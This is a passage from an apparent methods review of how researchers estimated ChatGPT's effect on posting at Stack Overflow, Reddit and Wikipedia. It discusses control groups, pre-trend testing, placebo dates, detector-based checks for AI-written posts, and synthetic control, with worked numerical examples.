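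The earlier decline could still explain a good part of the 15 per cent. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are about 36 weeks apart. Over that time, the old trend would have reduced weekly posts by some 5,000, or 8 per cent of 60,000. If posting on the four controls had been stable, the regression would have shown about half of its effect even if nobody had used ChatGPT. If posting on the controls was also falling, subtracting that fall would have removed some or all of this false effect.

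Platform-specific trends are meant to deal with this problem, and the estimate with them, −0.170, is reassuringly close to the estimate without them. But they work only if the logarithm of each platform's posts would have kept following a straight line. A loss of 7,000 posts is 6 per cent of 110,000 but 12 per cent of 60,000, so a site that loses the same number every year falls increasingly fast on a logarithmic scale. A straight line through the earlier years would therefore predict too small a fall for 2023, probably by a few percentage points. The draft also fitted its trends to all the data, including the months after the release, so the trends absorb part of any growing effect and pull the estimate towards zero.

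Stack Overflow also complicated the comparison by banning answers written by ChatGPT within a week of its release. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, found that users posted noticeably fewer questions and answers after it, and that fewer people contributed for the first time. *Unraveling the Impact* and the platform comparison thus attribute a drop on the same site, over nearly the same weeks, to different events. Weekly data can hardly separate two events a few days apart. The ban would not have existed without ChatGPT, so its effect is part of the total effect of the release, but answerers leaving because of the new rules is a different mechanism from programmers taking their questions to a chatbot.

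A ban or a general loss of interest in the site would not obviously affect some programming languages more than others, so comparing languages helps isolate ChatGPT's effect. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted a separate trend for each of 69 languages and measured how much its slope changed at the release. Posts tended to fall more for languages with more public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, with a correlation of −0.45. ChatGPT learned from such code, so it was probably best at those languages. Python and JavaScript were among the most affected, while posts about CUDA, which programmers use to run machine learning on graphics cards, rose slightly.

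We would expect this pattern if programmers were turning to ChatGPT wherever it worked well. It is not conclusive, because popular languages also have the most old answers that people can find with a search engine. But a decline caused by people finding old answers should have been gradual, and would not have sped up in the winter of 2022.

A survey of 89,184 developers in May 2023 weakly supports the same conclusion. Among otherwise similar respondents, those who used ChatGPT regularly were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week, a relative difference of 2.7 per cent. Stack Overflow recruited most of the respondents through its own channels, so people who had already left because of ChatGPT were unlikely to take part.

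### Why one treated platform gives little basis for a standard error

The regression's 370 observations provide less information than 370 independent ones would, because they come from the same five platforms over 74 weeks, and only one of the five is treated.

The published standard error of 0.058 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 5 per cent to one of about 24 per cent. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated it by clustering the observations by month, which allows for shocks shared by weeks in the same month but treats different months as independent. Suppose Stack Overflow had changed its front page in December 2022 and lost posts until May as a result. Clustering by month would count each month's shortfall as separate evidence of an effect of ChatGPT, even though the front-page change had caused them all.

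A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $u_p$ be the change in log posts that platform $p$ would have had for reasons of its own, such as new rules or a new competitor. The estimate is then

$$\hat{\beta} = \beta + u_{\text{SO}} - \tfrac{1}{4}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4)$$

If these changes are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in $\hat{\beta}$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/4}$, or about $1.12\sigma$. Collecting more weeks of data does not reduce it. Adding more control platforms would bring it closer to $\sigma$ but not below, because the estimate would still include Stack Overflow's own $u$.

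Researchers would also have to estimate $\sigma$, and could do so only from the differences among the four controls. With only four controls, and assuming a normal distribution, an effect has to be about 3.6 times their standard deviation to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The average effect of −0.163 would be significant only if that standard deviation were below about 5 log points, and the fall of 25 per cent at the end of April (−0.288 in logarithms) only if it were below about 8. It would be rather surprising if a research mathematics forum and a Chinese programming forum had changed by such similar amounts.

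Another way to judge the estimate is to pretend that each of the five platforms in turn was the treated one and see whether Stack Overflow's estimate stands out. By chance alone, it would be the largest of the five one time in five, so the p-value can never be lower than 0.20, however large the fall.

The effect may still be real. A loss of a quarter of all posts within months of a known event is large, and the differences between languages provide further evidence, which a standard error cannot capture. But the reported interval is too narrow if posting trends on different platforms often diverge for months at a time, and five platforms are too few to tell whether they do.

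Splitting the treated platform into many parts allows comparisons between those parts, but it does not supply more independent treated units for estimating the overall effect. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) followed the 50 most popular topics on Stack Overflow separately. These are not 50 independent units, because a change in the site's rules or search ranking would affect all of them at once.

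### Other estimates and their comparison groups

Burtch and colleagues did not use other platforms as controls for the number of questions. They compared each topic with itself one year earlier, so that the winter of 2021–22 stands in for a winter without ChatGPT:

$$\hat{\tau} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{winter 22–23}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{autumn 22}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{winter 21–22}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{autumn 21}})$$

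Subtracting an earlier year's autumn-to-winter change removes the Christmas dip and anything else that recurs every year. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this leaves long-running trends uncontrolled, which seems too strong. If a topic loses 100 questions between every autumn and the following winter, the subtraction removes that loss. It cannot remove a decline that was speeding up, or the effect of an event that happened in only one of the two winters.

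By this measure, questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 20 per cent within 15 weeks, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Visits to the site fell too, by about a million a day or 12 per cent, relative to a weighted combination of other popular websites. But Burtch and colleagues found no decline when they repeated the question analysis for Reddit communities covering the same programming topics. They suggest that Reddit's developer communities have stronger social ties, which a chatbot cannot replace. Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers could also explain the difference, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

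Gao and Hahn (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, did find a decline on Reddit, in communities that give advice on topics such as relationships and health. They too used the previous year as the control. As Ibrahim and Zaki report it, posts in 17 such communities fell by 0.227 per 10,000 members per day, or 8.3 per cent of the average. This rate would fall by the same 8.3 per cent if membership grew by 9 per cent and the number of posts stayed the same. Using the previous year as a control removes this effect only if membership grew equally fast in both years. Ibrahim and Zaki's own study, which compares informational communities with hobby communities on Reddit, found no decline.

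*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that questions on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 14.1 per cent, with the fall reaching 27.9 per cent by May 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the study's comparison as one within Stack Overflow. An earlier version, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (2023), estimated an average fall of only 2.6 per cent. That version also reported evidence of parallel trends, so passing a parallel-trends check evidently did not settle the size of the effect.

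Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, studied Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow. They attribute most of the drop in questions to casual users, who asked about 18.2 per cent fewer. Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, compared Reddit communities for the SAT, an American college admission test, with their own earlier trend rather than with a control group. Students' requests for explanations did not fall at the release, and questions about how to prepare grew faster after it.

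*Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* (Shan and Qiu, 2026) seems to contradict the other studies, because it found a rise in answers. It compared Stack Overflow users who used AI with users who did not. Those who used it contributed almost 17 per cent more answers a day, and the answers were about 23 per cent shorter, according to Alsup (2025), in *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*. Very heavy use weakened the increase. This effect is on people who go on answering, so the total could still fall if enough others leave. Users also chose whether to use AI, and someone planning to answer more questions has more reason to try it.

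| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | Questions on Stack Overflow | Previous five months | −14% |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Posts on Stack Overflow | Four other platforms | −15% on average, about −25% by late April 2023 |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions on Stack Overflow | Four other platforms | −10% on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Questions on Stack Overflow | Same topics, one year earlier | About −20% within 15 weeks |
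| Burtch and colleagues | Posts in Reddit developer communities | Same communities, one year earlier | No detectable fall |
| Xue and colleagues (2026) | Questions on Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | −14% on average, −28% by May 2023 |
| Quinn and Gutt | Questions from casual users of Stack Exchange | Difference-in-differences by type of user | −18% |
| Gao and Hahn | Posts per member in Reddit advice communities | Same communities, one year earlier | −8% |
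| Koonchanok | Requests for explanations in SAT communities | Own earlier trend | No immediate fall |
| Shan and Qiu | Answers a day from users of AI | Users who did not use AI | +17% |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the estimates cover the same period, though the difference between Stack Overflow and Reddit remains. Reviews often compare del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' 25 per cent with Xue and colleagues' 14 per cent, but the first is the effect at the end of April and the second is an average over several months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' average is 15 per cent, and Xue and colleagues' spring figure is 28 per cent.

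Studies disagree about which users stopped posting after ChatGPT's release. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions became older on average, which suggests that newcomers were leaving, and the 2026 study by Xue and colleagues found a larger effect among inexperienced users. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that, relative to the control platforms, posts by first-time users fell by 8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts. The different control groups may explain the disagreement. If newcomers were leaving all such forums that winter, a comparison with other forums would exclude that loss from the estimated effect of ChatGPT, while a comparison with the previous year would include it.

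### Wikipedia

Controls are harder to find for Wikipedia, because people might ask a chatbot about the subject of almost any article. Researchers have found them in two ways.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl compared twelve language editions of Wikipedia, using languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was unavailable as the less exposed group. After the release, edits and editor numbers did not fall, and page views and visitor numbers rose, though they rose less in the languages where ChatGPT was available. A difference-in-differences estimate can therefore be negative while activity is growing. Interpreting that estimate as a negative effect of ChatGPT requires assuming that the more exposed editions would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest.

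Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia articles rather than language editions. They treated articles as exposed if their content resembled what ChatGPT wrote on the same subject, and used dissimilar articles as the baseline. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after the release than the dissimilar ones. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects in this study as bounded. Comparing articles removes the effect of any event that affects all of Wikipedia equally, whereas comparing language editions does not remove the effect of an event that affects only some languages. But comparing articles does not measure the loss of readers who gave up Wikipedia altogether, because they stopped reading both kinds of article.

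### How the control group changes the answer

The choice of control group determines which causes remain in the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT reduces Python questions on Stack Overflow by 25 per cent and questions about Docker, a tool for packaging software, by 15 per cent. In the same months, a dispute with moderators drives away a tenth of the site's users, whatever they ask about. Together, these effects reduce Python questions to 67.5 per cent of their earlier number and Docker questions to 76.5 per cent.

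Comparing Python questions with Docker questions on the same site gives a fall of 12 per cent. This removes the effect of the dispute, but it also removes much of ChatGPT's effect, because ChatGPT affected Docker questions too. Comparing Python questions with an unaffected forum elsewhere gives a fall of 32.5 per cent, which wrongly attributes the effect of the dispute to ChatGPT. The true figure lies between the two. Controls from the same site tend to give estimates that are too small when the product affects everyone on it. Controls from other sites don't account for events that affected only the treated site, and those events can bias the estimate in either direction.

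Using both kinds of control is therefore more informative than using one, provided the researcher can say which way each is likely to be wrong. On Stack Overflow, comparisons with other forums and within the site both give an average fall of roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the first six months, excluding the early estimate of 2.6 per cent. This makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to an event that affected only Stack Overflow. On Reddit, the previous year served as the control for both the advice communities, which declined, and the developer communities, which did not, so the choice of control alone cannot explain that difference.

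A platform can also stop being a valid control over time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided not to extend their regression beyond May 2023 because people in Russia and China had since gained access to other capable models, and newer models had become much better at mathematics. None of the four comparison forums was still a valid control, and a longer comparison would have shown a shrinking gap between Stack Overflow and the others even if ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow had kept growing.

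## Whether the parallel-trends assumption holds

Nobody can test the parallel-trends assumption directly, because the counterfactual is unobservable. But researchers can compare how the two groups changed before the release. ChatGPT had no effect then, so any difference between those changes is either sampling noise or drift, meaning movement with other causes.

Steady drift before the release is a good reason to doubt the assumption, because its causes probably did not stop on 30 November 2022. The absence of drift is weaker evidence in its favour. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* points out that trends that were exactly parallel before an event need not stay parallel after it. For example, the layoffs at American technology companies in the winter of 2022–23 would not have shown up in Stack Overflow's earlier trend.

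### Why a comparison can pass a pre-trend test and still be wrong

To check earlier trends, researchers usually calculate a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each period $s$, measured from a reference period just before the release (period 0):

$$\hat{\beta}_s = (\bar{Y}_{T,s} - \bar{Y}_{T,0}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,s} - \bar{Y}_{C,0})$$

If the groups were moving in parallel, the estimates for periods before the release should be close to zero. In the most common version of the pre-trend test, a comparison passes if none of these estimates differs significantly from zero.

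A comparison can also pass because the data are too noisy to reveal the drift. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, showed that these tests can have low power (a low probability of detecting drift that exists), and that relying on a passed test can make the bias worse. Roth found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted such estimates, and could reanalyse 12. For each, Roth calculated how steep a straight-line drift would have to be for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. Drift that steep would often have biased the result by about as much as the whole effect the paper reported. In the worst case, with drift that the test would detect half the time, a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time.

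Suppose, for example, that ChatGPT had no effect on a word, but that the word had been gaining 10 log points a year on its control since 2021. A researcher compares 2021 and 2023 with 2022, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 log points. On average, the estimate is −10 for 2021 and +10 for 2023. These averages are two standard errors from zero, so each estimate is significant about half the time. The pre-trend test, which uses the 2021 estimate, therefore misses the drift in about half of samples, and the 2023 estimate shows a false effect in about half.

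The average false effect is larger in samples that pass the pre-trend test than in all samples. Both estimates use 2022 as their reference, so if the word happened to be unusually rare that year, the estimate for 2021 moves closer to zero, which helps the comparison pass, and the estimate for 2023 moves further above zero, which inflates the false effect. With equal and independent noise in each year, the average false effect among the comparisons that pass is 12 log points instead of 10, and about two thirds of these effects are significant. Roth found that in most of the 12 papers, this selection would add to the bias from a straight-line drift.

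Adding earlier periods makes a pre-trends test more powerful only if the drift was already present in them. Roth's example is a study of COVID-19 cases, where parallel trends before 2019 would be very weak evidence for the assumption.

The test result also depends on how much data the researcher has. In the simulations of *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a test with 1,000 units detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63 per cent of the time. A test on five platforms would presumably do much worse. With very large datasets, a comparison can fail the test because the data are precise enough to reveal a trivial drift. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia with other language editions around the launch of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. Several of its pre-launch estimates were close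 to zero but statistically significant.

Some newer methods avoid treating a non-significant pre-trend test as proof that trends were parallel. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) requires researchers to decide first how much drift they could safely ignore. The comparison passes only if the data show that the drift was smaller, so noisy data make passing harder. *An Averaging Alternative to Pre-Trend Testing* (2026) replaces the pass-or-fail decision with a weighted average of the estimates from all available earlier periods.

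*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Roth's power calculation to an estimate of ChatGPT's effect on grades. It compares grades in courses that rely on homework and essays, which students can do with AI, with grades in courses that rely on supervised exams and presentations. The paper's test had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a straight-line drift of 0.013 grade points per period, which would have biased the estimate by 0.121 points on a four-point scale. Chirikov's earlier study of a Texas university reported an effect of 0.12 points, so drift that the test would miss half the time could by itself produce an effect of the disputed size.

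### Allowing for a stated amount of drift

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the test with an explicit limit on drift. Each estimate after the release is the sum of the effect $\tau_t$ and the drift $\delta_t$ since the reference period:

$$\beta_t = \tau_t + \delta_t$$

Under parallel trends, $\delta_t$ is zero after the release. Rambachan and Roth instead allow any drift up to a limit that the researcher chooses, and calculate the range of effects that remain possible. One such limit ties the drift to what happened before:

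$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \;\le\; \bar{M} \cdot \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s|$$

When $\bar{M} = 1$, the gap between the groups can change in any one period by as much as its largest earlier change. Parallel trends is the case $\bar{M} = 0$, where the gap cannot change at all.

Suppose that the gap between a treated word and its control widened by 4 log points in the year before the release, and that the estimate one year after it is 16. With $\bar{M} = 1$, the drift lies between −4 and +4, so the effect lies between 12 and 20. With $\bar{M} = 2$, it lies between 8 and 24. An effect of zero becomes possible only at $\bar{M} = 4$, so a sceptic would have to argue that drift became four times as large just as ChatGPT came out. (The published method also adds sampling error, which these figures leave out.)

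For a slow long-term trend, the limit should instead be on how much the drift can change from one period to the next. If the drift stays constant, the trend widens the gap by another 4 log points and the effect is 12. If the drift can change by up to 3, next year's drift is between 1 and 7 and the effect is between 9 and 15.

The range widens quickly over time when the limit applies to each period separately. Six periods after the release, a gap that can move by 4 log points per period may have moved by 24. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' results show how severe this can be:

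| Drift allowed after the release | Interval for the effect on grades |
|---|---|
| None | −0.080 to 0.088 |
| A straight line of any slope | −0.118 to 0.057 |
| Up to the largest movement before the pandemic ($\bar{M} = 1$) | −0.528 to 0.580 |

The last interval extends more than half a grade point in each direction, so it rules out few effect sizes. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no robust evidence of higher grades, but they do not conclude that the effect is close to zero.

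*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) applies the same method to the effect of Google's AI Overviews on Reddit. Google does not let these summaries cite communities with adult content, so the study uses those communities as controls. Daily comments in the other communities rose by 12 per cent relative to the controls. In one of the sensitivity checks, the effect stayed significant only up to $\bar{M} = 0.5$. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that any drift between the groups unrelated to AI Overviews was at most half as large after the launch as the largest movement before it. Whether that limit is reasonable is a matter of judgement.

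### Levels or logarithms

In the invented podcast figures, the choice of scale changed the size of the effect. It can also reverse its sign. Suppose a treated word rises from 10 to 15 uses per million and a control word from 100 to 110.

| | Uses per million | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Change in treated word | +5 | +0.405 |
| Change in control word | +10 | +0.095 |
| Treated word's counterfactual | 20 per million | 11 per million |
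| **Estimated effect** | **−5** | **+0.310** |

The release is estimated to have made the word rarer than it would otherwise have been if the analysis uses levels, but 36 per cent more common if it uses logarithms.

As with *delve* and *borrow*, the parallel-trends assumption is easier to defend in logarithms than in levels. In levels, it can imply a negative counterfactual frequency. If the control had fallen from 100 to 85, the treated word would have had to fall from 10 to −5.

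Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds on every order-preserving scale only if the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, would have changed in the same way in both groups without treatment. In practice, this requires that treatment was as good as random, that outcomes in each group would not have changed over time, or that each group is a mixture of these two kinds of units. The words ChatGPT uses unusually often are not a random selection, and word use changes all the time, so researchers studying word use need a specific reason for their choice of scale.

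Data can sometimes show that parallel trends depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Roth and Sant'Anna used the wages of workers in American states that did not raise their minimum wage to predict the distribution of wages in states that did. When they started from 2007, their prediction for 2015 included an impossible result, a negative number of people earning between about 5 and 7 dollars an hour, so parallel trends could not have held on every scale. They found no such contradiction when they started from 2010, but they warn that this does not prove the choice of scale is harmless.

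Earlier data can also help researchers choose between levels and logarithms. If the treated word had risen from 9 to 10 uses per million in the year before the release and the control from 90 to 100, the two would have moved in parallel in logarithms but not in levels. But this is another pre-trend check, and noise can distort its result in the same way.

### Advice on Reddit after ChatGPT

Ibrahim and Zaki (September 2026) measured drift by running their entire analysis on dates before ChatGPT existed. They counted monthly posts in 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, where a chatbot could answer the questions. Their controls were 90 hobby communities with a similar range of sizes, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos. They sorted communities into groups before calculating any outcome, and kept only those with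 an unbroken record for the 59 months before the release.

Posting varies by season, so the study compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same six months a year later and left out the months between. Its regression was similar to the one for Stack Overflow, but used communities instead of platforms and months instead of weeks.

Posts in informational communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to hobby communities (coefficient 0.050, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.135). The interval includes zero, so this is not good evidence of a rise, but the interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4 per cent. Most earlier estimates for Reddit advice communities and Stack Overflow were falls of 8 to 25 per cent, although the 8 per cent estimate, from Gao and Hahn, is for posts per member and so is not strictly comparable with this one. Leaving out any one informational community kept the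 coefficient between 0.035 and 0.071.

### Sixty-six placebo dates

Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the comparison at placebo dates, or pretend release dates, using all 66 earlier dates that allowed the same pair of six-month windows. ChatGPT's true effect at each of these dates is zero, so the estimates consist entirely of drift and noise. They compared three groups with the hobby communities: the informational communities, 29 emotional-support communities such as r/GriefSupport, and six curiosity communities such as r/explainlikeimfive.

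| Type of community | Estimate at ChatGPT's release | Average at placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 |
| Emotional support | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 |

An ordinary significance test can be badly misleading when a group was already declining relative to its controls, as the curiosity communities were. After the release, their posts fell by 18.3 per cent relative to the controls (p = 0.002), and an effect of ChatGPT seems plausible because a chatbot answers the kind of question people ask there. But the estimate was also negative at all 66 placebo dates, and the average corresponds to a fall of 18 per cent a year. The p-value shows only that the change was unlikely to be zero, not that the decline became any faster after the release.

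ChatGPT could still have affected curiosity communities. Subtracting the average drift from the confidence interval leaves a range from a fall of about 12 per cent to a rise of about 13 per cent. ChatGPT could also have replaced whatever was drawing people away before, without changing the rate of decline.

Ibrahim and Zaki write that every estimate matches its earlier trend, but the match is loose for emotional-support communities. Posting in these communities had been growing by about 10 log points a year on average, and it fell by 2 after the release. It is unclear from this comparison whether ChatGPT affected them, because the placebo estimates vary so widely that −0.018 is not unusual among them, and the growth had already levelled off by late 2021. Someone who expected the average growth to continue would conclude that ChatGPT reduced posting by about 11 per cent.

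They also argue that in a study without controls from the same period, drift alone could have produced any of the published estimates. This is plausible for Reddit, where types of community moved apart by up to 30 log points a year. The argument is less convincing for Stack Overflow, because they tested no placebo dates there and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used controls from the same period.

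Zhang and colleagues tested three placebo dates in early 2024, with 30 days on either side of each. The only significant result among the six estimates was a fall in the number of people commenting around the date of Reddit's stock-market listing. Windows this short can reveal a sudden break, but they can easily miss a drift that builds up over a year.

### Whether AI-written posts could hide a fall

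Human posting could have fallen while the total number of posts held steady, if machine-written posts made up the difference. Ibrahim and Zaki's interval excludes a fall of 8.3 per cent. They calculated that it would no longer do so if the machine-written share had risen by at least 5.1 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities.

To check this, they scored 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25 with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that gives higher scores to text that looks machine-written. They then applied difference-in-differences to the average scores, without labelling any post as human or AI. The differencing cancels any constant bias the detector has towards a community's way of writing. The average score in informational communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities.

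To convert the rise of 0.053 into a share of posts, the researchers had four language models write posts for 300 real titles. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 higher than human ones, so the rise corresponds to 2.1 per cent of posts (0.053 / 2.48). GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, was the hardest of the four to detect. Its posts scored only 1.56 higher, which gives 3.4 per cent.

Both figures are below 5.1, but they are quite uncertain. Only the GPT-4o version has a confidence interval entirely below that threshold. For the other models, the upper limit is between 5.4 and 6.5. The detector also cannot score posts shorter than 200 characters. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept only posts of at least 500 characters, the estimates rose to between 3.5 and 5.6 per cent.

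The 223,775 comments showed no comparable rise. This check relied mainly on a second detector, Binoculars, which could recognise comments by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but could not reliably recognise those by the other two models. AI-written text is therefore unlikely to be hiding a large fall, but it could still be hiding a fall of a few per cent.

### The rise in 2024–25

The main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used ChatGPT than do now. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also compared the period from January 2021 to November 2022 with the period from January 2024 to November 2025. In this longer comparison, posts in informational communities rose by 24 per cent relative to posts in hobby communities (p = 0.04).

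They decline to attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Google signed a deal to license Reddit's content in February 2024 and launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and both may have changed how many people reach Reddit through search. Some of the additional posts may also be machine-written. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable effect of AI Overviews on the number of posts, but their treated group included both informational and hobby communities, so they did not measure whether one kind gained more than the other.

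The long comparison also has only one placebo run. For informational communities, the placebo run gave +0.092 and the actual estimate was +0.218. For curiosity communities, the figures were −0.561 and −0.251. Subtracting the placebo figure from the actual estimate would imply that ChatGPT raised posting in curiosity communities by 36 per cent. It seems much more likely that the steep earlier decline slowed on its own.

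Ibrahim and Zaki still think the rise makes a large, late decline hard to believe. Even a decline of 8.3 per cent would be consistent with the rise only if other causes had raised informational posting by about a third relative to hobby communities. That would be a large increase, but it is possible, because the gap between the two groups briefly reached 36 log points in early 2024, after the licensing deal and before AI Overviews.

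### How much drift would overturn the main result

The main comparison was not very sensitive. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated in advance that it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall only if the fall was at least about 14 per cent. The standard error they obtained, 0.043, implies a slightly better threshold of about 11 per cent. With that standard error, a true fall of 8.3 per cent would have had only about an even chance of producing a significant result. The confidence interval excludes a fall of that size because the estimate happened to be positive, and the exclusion is valid only if drift averaged zero.

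The placebo dates allow a check that does not need this assumption. Suppose that drift at the release was somewhere in the range that informational communities showed before, from −0.133 to +0.093. The effect is the estimate minus the drift:

$$0.050 - 0.093 = -0.043 \qquad\qquad 0.050 - (-0.133) = +0.183$$

The effect could then be anything from a fall of 4.2 per cent to a rise of 20 per cent. This range replaces the confidence interval. Adding the two would extend the lower limit to a fall of 12 per cent, but it would count sampling noise twice, because every placebo estimate already contains it. Estimates for the five December placebo dates, which overlap much less than the full set, had a standard deviation of 0.052. The usual standard error was 0.048, so noise alone could explain most of the spread.

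de Chaisemartin (2026), in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, turned the same idea into a formal test. The researcher subtracts a possible effect from the estimate at the release and ranks the absolute size of what remains among the absolute sizes of the earlier estimates. If the remainder is unusually large, the researcher rejects that effect. The test does not require parallel trends. It requires only that the size of the drift, whatever its direction, follows the same distribution before and after the release.

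If the direction of drift is unpredictable, a drift of +0.133 is as plausible as the −0.133 that Ibrahim and Zaki observed. Taking 0.133, the largest value, as a rough limit in both directions puts the effect between a fall of 8.0 per cent and a rise of 20 per cent. Gao and Hahn's fall of 8.3 per cent is just outside that range.

Even this range is not a 95 per cent interval, because the placebo comparisons overlap. Those that start a month apart share ten of their twelve months, so the 66 estimates contain little more information than five or six independent ones would. If there were five independent estimates, and drift at the release came from the same distribution, that drift would have a one-in-six chance of being larger than all five. A fall of about 8 per cent in Reddit's informational communities therefore remains possible. Larger falls are much harder to reconcile with the data.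 Drift would have had to reach +0.201 to hide a fall of 14 per cent, which is 1.5 times the largest movement at any placebo date, and +0.338 to hide a fall of 25 per cent.

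## Synthetic control applied to spoken words

In the comparisons so far, researchers chose a control group by judgement and had to defend the choice. With synthetic control, they calculate one as a weighted average of control units. The weights make the average follow the treated unit as closely as possible before the release, and the average's path after the release serves as the counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues used the method on podcasts, building a synthetic version of *delve* out of other words.

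### How the weights work

In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method to study Proposition 99, a tobacco control programme that California introduced in 1988. Other states made a poor control group because 38 of them averaged 114 packs of cigarettes sold per person in 1988, against 90 in California. A weighted average of five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah) came to 92 packs, and also matched California's sales in 1975 and 1980. By 2000, California's annual sales were about 26 packs per person lower than in this synthetic California.

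The 38 states form the donor pool, the control units from which a synthetic control may be built. In the simplest version, researchers choose the weights $w_j$ to minimise the squared error over all periods up to the last one before the event, $T_0$:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{t \le T_0}\Big(Y_{1t} - \sum_{j} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2 \qquad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome for the treated unit and $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome for donor $j$. (Abadie and colleagues also matched California on other characteristics, such as cigarette prices and beer consumption.) The estimated effect in each later period is the gap between the treated unit's outcome and the same weighted average of the donors' outcomes.

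Suppose there are two donor words and three periods before the release:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Donor B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Treated word | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Synthetic control (half A, half B) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

With equal weights, the synthetic control matches the treated word exactly in all three periods. After the release, the synthetic control reaches 7 and the treated word reaches 10, so the estimated effect is 3.

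Difference-in-differences would also give an effect of 3 here, whichever donor served as the control, because all three words were rising by one per period. The two methods give different results when the donors have different trends. Suppose donor A stays at 4 throughout, while donor B is at 4, 6 and 8 before the release and 10 after it. Equal weights still match the treated word's 4, 5 and 6, and still predict 7 after the release. But difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4 with donor A as the control and 2 with donor B, because neither donor's trend was parallel to the treated word's.

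Abadie (2021) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* that the two restrictions on the weights prevent extrapolation. The weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest donors. If a word is more common, or has been growing faster, than every donor, no set of weights will match it. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor. Researchers can allow negative weights, which usually improves the fit, but the counterfactual may then lie far outside the observed data.

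Another consequence is that most weights come out as zero, as 33 of the 38 did for California, so readers can see exactly which units make up the counterfactual and judge whether they are sensible comparisons.

### What a close fit before the release is worth

Matching the past is useful only if it helps to predict what would have happened next. Abadie and colleagues justify this with a model in which some hidden influence affects different units to different degrees. Without their terms for observed characteristics, it is

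$$Y_{jt}(0) = \delta_t + \lambda_t\,\mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

For podcasts, $\delta_t$ could be a change that affects all words equally, such as longer episodes. $\lambda_t$ could be how much people talk about the pandemic in month $t$, $\mu_j$ could be how strongly the use of word $j$ rises and falls with that talk, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ could be random noise. Difference-in-differences is the special case in which $\lambda_t$ never changes.

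Suppose a treated word has $\mu = 1$ and a control word has $\mu = 0$. If talk about the pandemic falls by 10 log points after the release, use of the treated word falls by the same amount and use of the control word doesn't, so difference-in-differences gives a false effect of −10. Weighting two donors with $\mu = 0$ and $\mu = 2$ equally gives a synthetic control with $\mu = 1$, which removes the false effect.

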